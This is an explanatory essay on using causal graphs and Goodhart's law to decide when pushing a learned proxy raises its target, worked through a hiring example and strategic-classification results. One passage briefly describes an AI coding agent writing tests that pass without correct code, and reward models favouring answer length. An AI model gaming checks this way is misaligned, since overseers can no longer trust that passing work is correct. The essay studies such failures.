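# Using causal graphs to decide whether a learned proxy is safe to optimise

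## Proxies, predictions and causal graphs

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or predict in place of a target, the quantity they care about but cannot easily observe. Doctors monitor blood pressure because strokes take years to occur, and schools use exam marks because nobody can observe learning directly. Increasingly, the proxy is the output of a learned predictor, a statistical model fitted to past data. The predictor takes the features of a case and returns an estimate of the target, called a score.

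A useful proxy rises and falls with its target in the data, but whether raising the proxy also raises the target depends on why they move together. Causal graphs are a way to write down a guess about the reason precisely enough to calculate with it.

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in 1976, in the volumes from a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and credits it with the first reference to what became known as Goodhart's law.

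### A hiring example

A firm hiring software engineers may have skill as its target, but a CV shows little of it. Open-source projects publish their code and a record of who changed what, so a recruiter can count an applicant's contributions in a minute. Some employers say they would act on such counts. *The Open Source Resume* (Saha, D'Andria and Menezes, 2025) reports interviews with 20 US hiring managers about what they want from students. Seventeen named problem solving. As evidence of it, one manager wanted ten resolved issues (bug reports or feature requests) of varied kinds, and another wanted six reasonably hard ones. The study did not check whether students who meet these thresholds become better engineers.

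A learned predictor serves the same purpose with more features. *Towards Mining OSS Skills from GitHub Activity* (2022) describes DISKO, a tool that infers developers' skills from their GitHub activity. As a possible next step, the paper suggests regressing developers' self-rated skill on the tool's signals and using the fitted coefficients as weights. Such a model would predict self-rated skill, which is itself a proxy for actual skill. The paper also plans checks against peer ratings and skill tests, which have less personal bias.

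Let X be an engineer's contribution score and Y their skill, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose their correlation is 0.6, a figure made up for the arithmetic. Several things could explain this correlation. Writing open-source code may teach people things. Skilled engineers may contribute more because the work comes easily to them. Or some people may have free evenings, which they spend partly on practice and partly on public projects. Probably all of these operate to some degree, but they have very different consequences for a firm that wants to act on X.

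### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Behind the graph stands one structural equation per variable. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, write the general form as

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

where PAᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes (its parents in the graph) and Uᵢ for noise, meaning everything else that moves it. The sign := works as it does in a computer program. The right-hand side fixes the left-hand side, and nobody may rearrange the equation to make the effect produce the cause. The usual version also takes the noise terms to be independent of one another. That is a strong assumption, since any unrecorded influence on two variables at once violates it.

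Conditioning and intervening on such a model look similar but are different operations. Conditioning on X = 2 means looking only at the engineers who happen to have a score of 2, and E[Y | X = 2] is their average skill. Intervening, written do(X = 2), means setting everyone's score to 2 from outside. We compute the result by replacing the equation for X with the constant 2 and leaving every other equation unchanged, which deletes all the arrows into X in the graph. This assumes that the other mechanisms stay as they were, which is a claim about the world and can be false. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this assumption modularity in *Causal Inference*.

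Some small numbers show the gap. Suppose half of all engineers have free evenings. Of those, 80% contribute to open source and 70% would pass a hard skills test; of the rest, 20% contribute and 30% would pass. Suppose also that contributing itself teaches nothing. Among the contributors, 80% have free evenings, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Now make everyone contribute. Half of them have free evenings, as before, and the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50%, exactly what it was without the order. In symbols, with Z for free evenings:

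P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(z | x) P(Y | x, z)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(z) P(Y | x, z)

where each sum runs over the values of Z. Only the weights differ. An observed contribution is evidence about someone's evenings, and a compulsory one is not. The second formula lets an analyst work out the effect of an intervention from passive records, provided that the graph is right and that someone recorded Z. A job-training scheme that motivated people are likelier to join, an example that Wang and colleagues use, has the same shape: motivated people would do better at finding work with or without the course.

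Larger graphs can be read using three patterns. In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are associated until the analyst conditions on B, which means holding it fixed. The same is true in a fork, A ← B → C. For example, free evenings affect both contributions and skill, which links the two, but the link disappears among people with equal amounts of free time. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated but become related when the analyst conditions on B or on an effect of B. Suppose a firm interviews anyone with either an impressive public record or a glowing referral. The two may be unrelated among applicants, but they correlate negatively among interviewees, because an interviewee with a thin record almost certainly had the referral.

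Intervening on X removes every route that enters X through an arrowhead. The remaining routes run forward along the arrows from X to Y and carry the causal effect.

### One correlation, three structures

Each explanation of the 0.6 correlation now becomes a set of equations. All the noise terms are normal, independent and centred on zero.

- The proxy causes the target: X := noise (variance 1), and Y := 0.6X + noise (variance 0.64).
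- The target causes the proxy: Y := noise (variance 1), and X := 0.6Y + noise (variance 0.64).
- A common cause drives both: Z := noise (variance 1), X := √0.6 Z + noise (variance 0.4), and Y := √0.6 Z + separate noise (variance 0.4).

In the first structure, Y has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.6. The second structure is the same with X and Y swapped. In the third, each variable has variance 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, and their covariance is √0.6 × √0.6 = 0.6. Means, variances and covariance determine a two-variable normal distribution, so all three structures generate the same joint distribution of X and Y. No amount of data on those two variables alone would favour one structure over another.

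The forecasts therefore agree as well. For standard normal variables with correlation 0.6, the rule is E[Y | X = x] = 0.6x, which gives 1.2 at X = 2. Under the common cause, the same forecast goes through Z. At a score of 2, the expected Z is about √0.6 × 2 ≈ 1.55, which gives an expected skill of √0.6 × 1.55 ≈ 1.2.

Suppose an intervention sets X to 2. If the proxy causes the target, the equation for Y still contains X, so average skill becomes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If the target causes the proxy, the intervention replaces the equation for X but leaves Y := noise unchanged, so average skill stays at 0. If Z causes both, average skill also stays at 0, because the intervention removes Z's effect on X without changing Z. The three graphs give the same data and the same forecast of 1.2, but the intervention raises average skill only in the first.

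Schölkopf and von Kügelgen describe two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait of an organism. One gene causes the trait, and the other only shares a cause with it. Knocking out the causal gene reduces the trait, while knocking out the other has no effect. Both genes are still good predictors of the trait in unaltered organisms. They add that passive observation of two variables cannot show whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both share a cause, without background knowledge or further assumptions. Observing more variables sometimes resolves the ambiguity, but sometimes the competing graphs imply the same conditional independences (they are Markov equivalent), so independence tests cannot choose between them.

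### A sample selected on a common effect

Fourth, the correlation can come from who ends up in the data, even if neither variable affects the other and they share no cause.

Suppose the firm fits its predictor to its own staff and ties pay to an engineer's public record. Engineers whose skill exceeds their record leave for better pay, and the firm lets go of those whose record exceeds their skill, so the two roughly match in those who stay. Let X and Y be independent across the whole profession, each with mean 0 and variance 1.6, and define the mismatch G := X − Y + noise, where the noise has variance 16/15. The staff are the people with G = 0. Since G has variance 1.6 + 1.6 + 16/15 = 64/15, conditioning on it reduces the variances of X and Y by 1.6² ÷ (64/15) = 0.6, to 1 each, and creates a covariance of +0.6. Among the staff, X and Y are therefore standard normal with correlation 0.6, as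 in the other three structures.

An employee with a score of 2 has an expected skill of 1.2. But raising every employee's score to 2 changes nobody's skill, so average skill stays at 0. The score doesn't predict skill outside the firm either, because the two are unrelated in the profession as a whole.

### Forecasting, selecting and pushing

The information the firm needs depends on how it plans to use the score. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares a policymaker in a drought who is deciding whether to invest in a rain dance with another who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The umbrella decision requires only a forecast of rain, but the dance is worth the money only if it causes rain.

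Forecasting is the umbrella case. The firm estimates an engineer's skill and plans around the estimate, for example by budgeting for mentors. It needs to know that new cases come from the same process as the old ones, but not why X and Y are correlated.

Selecting on a proxy means choosing existing cases with high values and leaving them as they are, as a recruiter does. This also works without a causal graph, provided the pool resembles the data, and the fourth structure shows how a pool can fail to. Applicants picked at X = 2 predictably fall short of that score, with an average skill of 1.2, because a high score partly reflects luck or spare time. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the regressional form of Goodhart's law and hold that it affects every inexact measure. It is a mild problem, since 1.2 is still far above the average of 0.

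Pushing a proxy means acting to raise its value, as the firm would by telling its staff to contribute more. The effect of doing this depends on the causal graph.

| Source of the 0.6 correlation | Forecast for an employee at X = 2 | Mean skill of outside applicants picked at X = 2 | Mean skill after do(X = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy causes target | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Target causes proxy | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
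| Common cause | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Staff selected on a common effect | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

In practice, selecting tends to turn into pushing, because people find out what the recruiter counts. Saha and colleagues got each of their hiring managers to sign a promise to interview some students who met the manager's written criteria, then showed the documents to 59 students. These students reported more motivation to contribute than 591 who had not seen the documents, on five of seven scales. The result is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence about behaviour, since the 59 all came from one section of the course and the survey measured neither contributions nor skill. Applicants who respond to a criterion may improve or may merely game it, and *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats that distinction as a causal one. *Bridging prediction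 and intervention in social systems* (Jessica, 2025) presents a broader argument about automated decision systems by Lydia Liu, Deb Raji, Angela Zhou and their co-authors, who say that deploying a system built to predict amounts to a change of policy, because it alters how decision-makers act.

### What "safe to optimise" means

The notation do(X = 2) doesn't specify how the firm gets X to 2. Wang and colleagues discuss a standard example of this problem, the effect of obesity on heart disease. Obesity is not one well-defined treatment, so its effect is unclear. The same problem applies to contribution scores. The firm could raise them by paying a bonus per contribution, which might bring in many typo corrections, by giving everyone paid time for practice and public projects, or by sending people on courses.

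Suppose the common-cause structure is the true one, with Z as time. The bonus raises X alone, and skill stays at 0. Paid time acts on Z, and setting Z to 2/√0.6 ≈ 2.58 brings both the average score and average skill to 2, so skill exceeds the forecast of 1.2. If skill causes contributions instead, a course that raises the average score to 2 must have raised average skill to 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3. Whether raising X also raises Y can therefore depend on the action, even when the proxy, the data and the graph stay fixed.

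For that reason, a proxy is safe to optimise only relative to a set of available actions and a range of pressure. Within that range, every action in the set that raises the proxy must also raise the target. The range matters because real relationships rarely follow a straight line at every value of X. An engineer may learn a lot from a first serious contribution to a large project but probably learns very little from the two-hundredth. Manheim and Garrabrant also point out that successful optimisation can make a proxy less informative. Once the firm has fixed Z at 2.58 for everybody, the only variation left in X and Y is their separate noise, so the score no longer picks out the better engineers.

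A learned predictor adds ways to change the score, since changing any of its input features may change it. These features can occupy different places in the causal graph. A model might use both the number of difficult bugs an engineer has fixed and their number of profile followers, and weight the two equally because they predict skill equally well. An engineer who wants a higher score can then either fix hard bugs or buy followers.

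## Theory: which structures make a proxy safe to push

Fixing hard bugs and buying followers can raise an engineer's score by the same amount, but they act on different parts of the causal graph. Most of the theory consists of drawing small graphs and intervening on one variable at a time.

### Where the action lands

Manheim and Garrabrant use the term Goodhart effect for any case in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds. Regressional effects come from noise in the proxy, which is why applicants who scored 2 had an average skill of only 1.2. Extremal effects occur when selection reaches values of the proxy where the old relationship no longer holds. Adversarial effects come from other people with goals of their own. Causal effects come from the optimiser's own interventions, and the paper includes three diagrams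 of them.

In one diagram, the optimiser acts on a common cause of the goal and the metric. The paper's example is a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. The teacher trains general test-taking skills, which helps with both tests. Those skills were one reason the same students did well on both, and the training has changed them, so the remaining correlation comes from other factors and is probably weaker. Paid practice time similarly raised engineers' skill but left the contribution score useless for ranking them.

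Another diagram has an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. Suppose skilled engineers get more fixes accepted, and the score counts accepted fixes. A firm could give every engineer ten finished fixes to submit. The score would rise without any change in skill, and it would no longer carry any information about skill. In the last diagram, the optimiser sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

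Manheim and Garrabrant call all three cases causal Goodhart effects because the correlation between proxy and target weakens or disappears in each. The cases differ greatly for someone deciding whether to push a proxy, because paid practice time raises the target, while finished fixes and altered grades don't affect it. Pushing a proxy can succeed completely in raising the target and still stop the proxy from measuring it, so whether the target rises and whether the proxy still tracks it afterwards are separate questions.

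### Parents, children and siblings

Family terms can name the structures that could produce the 0.6 correlation. A parent proxy causes the target, a child proxy is an effect of it, and a sibling shares a cause with it. A disconnected proxy has no causal link to the target, so the correlation comes from chance or from the sampling method.

The table below assumes all effects are positive. "Set" means giving everyone the same value, as in do(X = x). Each action directly changes only the named variable unless otherwise noted in the row.

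| Proxy | Action | Effect on the target | Can the proxy still rank people afterwards? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Set the proxy | Rises | No, everyone has the same value | Safe to push |
| Parent | Set a cause of the proxy that has no other route to the target | Rises | Yes | Safe to push |
| Parent | Set the proxy by means that lower another cause of the target | Rises or falls | No | Unsafe until someone has measured both effects |
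| Child | Set the proxy | None | No | Read only |
| Child | Set an intermediary between target and proxy | None | No | Read only |
| Child | Set a cause of the target | Rises | Yes | Safe to push this way |
| Sibling | Set the proxy | None | No | Read only |
| Sibling | Set the common cause | Rises | No, if it was the only link | Safe to push this way, but find a new measure |
| Disconnected | Set the proxy | None | No | Don't push it, or rely on it outside the original sample |

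"Child" and "sibling" are easy to mix up in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) illustrates causal Goodhart with an AI coding agent that receives the order to add unit tests, small programs that check whether other code works. Tests usually accompany correct code because careful development produces both, but a language model can write tests that pass without any of that care. The paper defines the problem as a shared cause, which would make tests a sibling of correctness. It then describes tests as a symptom of good code, which would make them a child. For the order "add tests" this doesn't matter, since both structures get the same verdict. (Answer length raises a similar problem in reward models.)

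A proxy can be unsafe to push even when it is a parent of the target, meaning one of its direct causes. *Constructing Goodhart* retells the old story of Soviet nail factories that planners judged by the number of nails they made, and that turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number of nails is a cause of their total economic value, but so are size and strength, and a factory with a fixed supply of steel can raise the number by making each nail smaller. A tonne of steel makes 100,000 nails of ten grams or a million nails of one gram.

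The same thing could happen to the firm even if contributing teaches people a lot. Suppose each unit of contribution adds 0.6 to skill, but engineers make time for it by skipping mentored work that would have added 0.8. Skill then falls by 0.2 for each unit the proxy rises, even though the arrow from proxy to target is real and positive. Medical researchers call a version of this the surrogate paradox. An arrow from proxy to target is therefore not enough to make the proxy safe to push, because the action can also affect the target by other routes.

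*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the distinction between correlation and intervention to policies (whole ways of acting), and adds that the distinction doesn't make every proxy harmful. This matches the table, where the proxy is safe in several rows.

*On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, uses a different set of basic graphs. According to its abstract, a model that learns without taking the causal structure into account ends up with a proxy misaligned with the true goal. The paper separates three structures: ordinary confounding, a new structure it calls "mirror confounding", and a cascade adapted from earlier work. Each contains a true goal, a proxy, the features the model learns from and, in some cases, hidden variables. Including the features explicitly matters because a learned predictor's score is a function of several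 variables, which can have different relations to the target.

### When people respond to a score

A firm rarely sets an engineer's features itself. It announces or leaks a score, and applicants decide what to do about it. Miller and colleagues model that decision as a trade between benefit and cost. A person with features x chooses the action a that maximises

f(x + a) − c(a; x)

where f is the score and c is what the change costs that person. Write Δ(x; f) for the features the person ends up with. The improvement that the score brings about is then

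I(f) = E[Y after each person's features move from x to Δ(x; f)] − E[Y]

The first term is a counterfactual. It is what each person's target would be if only the features they chose to change were replaced and their unrecorded background characteristics stayed the same. Miller and colleagues say that the score incentivises improvement if I(f) is positive, and gaming otherwise. "Gaming" here covers responses that lower the target as well as those that leave it unchanged. Because I(f) is an average, a score can count as incentivising improvement even when many people game it.

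It would be convenient if a score encouraged improvement exactly when it used causes of the target. Miller and colleagues give a short example in which this rule fails. In hiring terms, let X be practice, Y skill and Z a public record:

X := noise, Y := X + noise, Z := Y + noise

The score is Z, an effect of skill. Let p be the change in an applicant's practice and r the change in their record. The applicant maximises r minus the cost of the two changes. Miller and colleagues write this cost as a quadratic form with a symmetric matrix C whose determinant is 1, and find that the best response changes practice by −C₁₂ and the record by C₁₁. Each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, so skill also changes by −C₁₂. The following three cost functions fit their conditions.

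| Cost of changing practice by p and record by r | Best p | Best r | Change in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| p² − pr + ½r² | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| ½p² + ½r² | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| p² + pr + ½r² | −1 | +2 | −1 |

In the top row, the applicant maximises r − p² + pr − ½r². Setting the derivatives in p and r to zero gives r = 2p and r = 1 + p, so p = 1 and r = 2. The −pr term in the effort, p² − pr + ½r², means that the two changes take less effort together than separately. Raising the record by 2 would take 2 units of effort with no extra practice, but takes only 1 in total with one unit of practice. This would describe an applicant whose practice projects are worth publishing. In the bottom row the sign is reversed, as it might be if practice and self-promotion compete for the same evenings. The applicant then improves the record with the least effort by practising less.

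The graph, the data and the score are the same in all three rows, but skill goes up, stays the same or goes down. Avoiding non-causal features is therefore an unreliable rule. It would reject the score in the top row, which works, and it would allow a score based on a real cause, which can still fail, as in the nail factories. The firm needs to know which way of raising the score takes the least effort.

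### Good incentives and the direction of arrows

A firm can't avoid the causal problem by searching directly for a score that makes people improve. Miller and colleagues prove that a method that always found such a score would also reveal the directions of the arrows in a causal graph.

In the proof, someone owns an oracle, an imaginary device that is always correct. It takes the joint distribution of some features and a target, along with the cost of changing each feature. It returns a score with I(f) > 0, or "Fail" if no such score exists. The owner also has the skeleton of a causal graph, which is the graph without its arrowheads, and wants to restore them. For an edge between variables A and B, the owner proceeds as follows.

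1. Treat B as the target and everything else as features. Add an exact copy of A to the features, so that a person's original value of A stays on record after they change it.
2. Make changes to A free, and make any other change cost more than the highest possible score could repay. The variables have to be bounded for this to work. People will now change A or nothing.
3. Consult the oracle. If the true arrow runs from B to A, then A cannot influence B even indirectly, since that would create a cycle. No change to A moves B, no score can bring about improvement, and the output is "Fail".
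4. If the true arrow runs from A to B, some rule for choosing A from the other recorded variables raises the average of B. A score that pays 1 to people who follow that rule and 0 to everyone else makes everyone follow it, because doing so is free. A good score therefore exists, and the oracle has to return one.

The output thus gives the direction of the edge. Repeating the procedure once for each edge orients the whole graph.

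Step 4 assumes that for every arrow in the graph, some intervention on the cause raises the average of the effect. Miller and colleagues show that this holds when each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise, given faithfulness and some regularity conditions. They also show that it fails when Y := εX, where ε is independent of X and averages zero. Doubling X doubles the spread of Y, so X affects Y, but Y averages zero for every value of X.

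The theorem matters because the same normal distribution, with its correlation of 0.6, can arise whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions. A good score exists in the first case, but not in the second when people can change only their contributions. A method given only the data and the costs would return the same output in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

Miller and colleagues say their results are not hardness results as such. The proof does not show that causal modelling is computationally infeasible, and the only barrier is the familiar one that passive data often cannot determine a graph. The theorem takes the skeleton as given and derives the arrows from good incentives, without proving the converse. It also needs an oracle that succeeds with any cost function, including the rather artificial ones in step 2. A firm with one target and one real pool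 of applicants faces an easier problem, and may be able to solve it with only part of the graph. Later papers state the result more strongly than the theorem does. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) says designing good incentives is as hard as learning the underlying graph, and the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) calls the two equivalent.

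Specifying a cost function for people's actions also requires causal knowledge. Some earlier models predict what people will do by assuming that actions which raise a person's true quality have a higher cost than actions which don't. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who could construct such a cost function from data could also orient the edges of a causal graph whose skeleton is known. In a linear example with n causes of the target and m other features, 2(n + m) evaluations of the cost function are enough to identify the causes and the signs of their effects.

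### Accuracy against improvement

A firm usually wants its score both to predict skill accurately and to give people a reason to become more skilled. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) works out when these aims conflict. The paper measures accuracy by the squared error of the score after people have responded to it, and improvement by the change in the average target.

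If every available feature is a direct or indirect cause of the target, predicting the target and improving it don't conflict. The best score for both is the function that determines the target from its parents, and whatever it misses is noise that the features can neither predict nor change. The conflict arises when the score includes a proxy that is a child of the target. The target's noise reaches the proxy through the target, so including the proxy makes the score more accurate, but it also gives people a reason to spend effort on the proxy itself. If the noise is small, the proxy adds little accuracy and there is little trade-off.

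Their simplest example is again a chain from a cause X₁ through the target Y to a proxy X₂, with Y := X₁ + noise, X₂ := αY + noise, and α positive. People can change the cause by a₁ and the proxy directly by a₂, with a₁² + a₂² at most 1, and the firm scores them on the proxy alone. The score rises by αa₁ + a₂, so people do best by choosing a₁ and a₂ in the ratio α to 1. The target then rises by α/√(1 + α²), compared with a maximum of 1 if they changed only the cause. When the target strongly affects the proxy, improving the target is the efficient way to raise the score, so the target's improvement grows from 10% of the maximum at α = 0.1 to 71% at α = 1 and 95% at α = 3.

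Yan and colleagues use this to explain why universities rely on recommendation letters. A letter is an effect of research ability and is hard for applicants to change directly, so the easiest way to get a better one may well be to do better research. The argument would weaken if applicants found an easy way to get good letters without doing better research.

At α = 1, this chain is the same as the one in Miller and colleagues' example, where they found no improvement when the costs were equal and separate. The results differ because Miller and colleagues' applicants treat practice and record as separate quantities and bear the full cost of changing each, whereas Yan and colleagues' applicants know the graph and expect extra skill to improve their record at no further cost. So an applicant who doesn't realise that practice will eventually show in the record has a reason to work on the record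 directly instead. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles* studies this problem in a model where people may not know the score, the graph or both. Whether a proxy is safe can therefore depend on what applicants believe about the graph, even if the firm has the graph right.

Improving the outcome is also separate from keeping a score accurate. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, divide a predictor's inputs into causal features, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which only carry information about its unobserved causes. Suppose skill depends on practice and talent, and talented engineers attract followers. If engineers start to practise more, the relation between practice and skill still holds, and more of them are at the high end. If they buy followers, a count of 500 no longer indicates the same level of talent, because some of the people who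 now have 500 started with 50. The result for causal features requires the unobserved causes to be independent of the observed ones. If talented people also practise more, the old relation mixes the effect of practice with that of talent, and extra practice will raise skill less than that relation predicts.

People's responses to incentives can reveal the causal graph. Yan and colleagues propose rewarding one feature at a time and recording how the data change. Under their cost assumptions, people act on the rewarded feature and perhaps on its causes, but never on its effects, and n rounds are enough to recover every arrow among n features. The method requires a known skeleton, no hidden common causes, and people who know the graph and respond optimally. It also requires a firm willing to base a whole round of decisions on a single feature, such as hiring on follower counts.

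Another result limits the claim that designing good incentives requires learning the causal graph. When all effects and costs are linear, a firm can find the best available combinations of accuracy and improvement in at most 2n rounds of trial scores, even if the graph remains unknown. The firm still has to intervene, but it can learn directly how each score affects people.

### What the arrows leave out

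An arrow from contributions to skill doesn't show the shape of the effect. Suppose setting contributions to x results in an average skill of 0.6x − 0.1x². At x = 1, average skill is 0.5, close to the 0.6 given by the straight line 0.6x. It peaks at 0.9 when x = 3 and falls back to 0 at x = 6, where the line gives 3.6. The graph is correct at every x, but the proxy is safe to push only up to x = 3.

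Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as an extremal effect due to model insufficiency, because the analyst fitted a simple curve where the missing terms happened to be small. In their other type, regime change, the relationship itself differs in the new region. They mention wind speed, which depends on height in one way within the atmospheric boundary layer and in another way above it, so even unlimited data from near the ground would not show the change.

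A graph also omits how often large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a proxy M equal to the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, which is independent of G in most of their results. As a graph this is G → M ← ξ, a child proxy with noise. They model optimisation as keeping only the top fraction of cases by M, then examine the average of G in those cases and whether M and G still correlate there.

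If score and skill are normally distributed, selecting on the score works fairly well. As the cutoff rises, the correlation between score and skill among the engineers selected falls towards zero, but very slowly. At an overall correlation of 0.6, the top 1% of engineers by score have an average skill about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, though the correlation within that group is only about 0.23. The score has picked out skilled engineers, even though it is poor at separating the best of them from the very good.

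If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy has an exponential distribution, the average goal rises to a plateau, beyond which stricter selection doesn't improve it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, stricter selection eventually does harm. This happens when the goal is bounded as before and the discrepancy follows a power law, in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. The average goal rises at first, then drops sharply to where it would have been with no selection.

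Suppose the discrepancy follows a power law whose density falls as the fourth power. Discrepancies of at least d then average 1.5d. If the threshold for M is 10, a case with a goal of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, so its expected M if it passes is 15. A case with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of only 9, so its expected M if it passes is 1 + 13.5 = 14.5. The harm arises because the worst cases that pass have the highest scores on average, and raising the threshold favours them.

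These results give a rough limit on selectivity for thick-tailed errors. With overall correlation ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This fraction is just under half of all cases at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. For the contribution score the formula gives 1.33, which is above 1, so selecting any fraction of applicants can be counterproductive. The limit does not apply to every distribution. If both goal and discrepancy follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the proxy works better as selection gets stricter, and the correlation among survivors approaches 1.

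Independence is a big assumption here. A review of *when is goodhart catastrophic*, an online post with a similar tail result, calls the assumption implausible, since people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption in two cases.

In the first, goal and discrepancy are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal among survivors is approximately

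m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal varies more than the discrepancy, a is larger than b, and a + c must be positive. The goal then rises without limit as m rises, even though the correlation among survivors goes to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign. Because a + c is the covariance of the goal with the proxy, their relationship has the same sign in the extremes as in ordinary data when the variables are normal.

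The other case has no such guarantee. The goal follows an exponential distribution, and the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the average goal falls towards 0, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter. At high thresholds, doubling the threshold divides the average goal by 4 when the tail parameter is 3, and by 16 when it is 5, which gives a lighter tail. With independent errors, heavy tails were the danger, so how the goal and error depend on each other can matter as much as the tails.

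All of these models describe selecting. Conditioning on M > m leaves every arrow in place and changes nobody's goal. The models therefore limit the "read only" verdicts in the table of structures, because even reading a proxy can backfire if one reads only its most extreme values. But pushing often begins with selecting, since a planner scores many possible actions and carries out the highest-scoring one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases can be strategic plans or neural network weights, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the weak and strong forms to AI training objectives. Even if a planner's graph is perfect, occasional huge errors in estimating effects mean it will tend to pick the action with the most exaggerated estimate.

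El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system that adjusts its suggestions to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The measure used to choose the system's step size underestimates this drift because it gives the user's original taste a weight of 50, when the true weight is 5. Across 100,000 step sizes, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The step size that scored best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available step size scored 56,539. This is one simulation with parameters they chose, and they don't present it as compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal and still select an option that falls far short of the best one.

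The user and the recommender also form a loop, which an acyclic graph can represent only by giving each variable a separate copy for every time step. The talk abstract *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* proposes using dynamic causal models of feedback control to determine whether gains in a surrogate will keep improving its target as optimisation pressure grows. Its example is the Watt governor, which adjusts an engine's steam supply.

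### Is every failure a causal mistake?

Mateusz Bagiński, writing up Justin Shovelain's ideas for the research group Convergence Analysis, claims that "All Goodhart problems stem from misunderstanding the causal relationships" between intervention, target and measurement. An analyst may be wrong about the structure of the graph, the functions attached to its arrows or the distribution of the noise. The analyst may have learned these incorrectly, or learned them correctly before the world changed, or changed them by intervening. Someone who knew all the relevant facts and could compute with them would choose the best intervention.

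Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal Goodhart "does not require any uncertainty" or an incorrect understanding of the relationships. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Building enough windmills in one area will change the wind, so the model stops being valid there.

Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship. Bagiński requires that the result be disappointing and that the optimiser, on learning of it, recognise that a different intervention would have been better. If a firm that knows the full common-cause graph gives its staff paid time to practise, skill rises and the correlation between score and skill disappears, both as planned. This is a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition but not a failure under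 Bagiński's. Similarly, a firm whose applicants score 2 but turn out to average 1.2 made no mistake if it expected the shortfall and had no better way to choose.

Bagiński has the stronger argument about the windmills. He points out that, strictly speaking, an intervention on the variables in a causal diagram cannot break the diagram. If it seems to, the diagram was incomplete. In this case it lacked an arrow from windmills to wind, and a regulator who had drawn that arrow would have spaced the windmills out. Manheim and Garrabrant come close to conceding this when they attribute causal Goodhart effects to mistaken or missing understanding, or to "simple lack of foresight".

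For Bagiński's claim to hold, "causal misunderstanding" has to be broad enough to cover a reversed arrow, a curve that bends at x = 3, an error distribution with a thick tail, and applicants who discover that they can buy followers. He classifies the last case as a change in the environment between learning and acting. These mistakes have different remedies. An analyst can correct a reversed arrow by redrawing the graph, but has to estimate the error distribution to find a thick tail. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories overlap and are less tidy, but they are closer to what an analyst would check.

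They also observe that the harm done by a wrong graph depends on its use. Suppose a regulator believes that the metric drives the goal, but the two actually share a cause. If the regulator only selects on the metric, the mistake can add to regressional or extremal effects, but it cannot produce a causal one, since nobody has intervened. The same mistake does much more harm once the regulator intervenes on the metric. The regulator could try to infer the structure statistically before intervening, but *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* objects that this is difficult because inferring causal structure is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case as the number of variables grows.

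## What observational data can settle about the structure

Records of contributions and skill alone are not enough to determine why the two correlate at 0.6. Adding records of other variables sometimes settles the question, because causal graphs that imply the same relationship between contributions and skill can imply different relationships with a third variable. The usual evidence is conditional independence, which means that two variables are unrelated among cases with the same values of certain other variables.

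### Markov equivalence

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. The chain A → B → C, the fork A ← B → C and the reversed chain A ← B ← C are equivalent because each implies only that A and C are independent given B.

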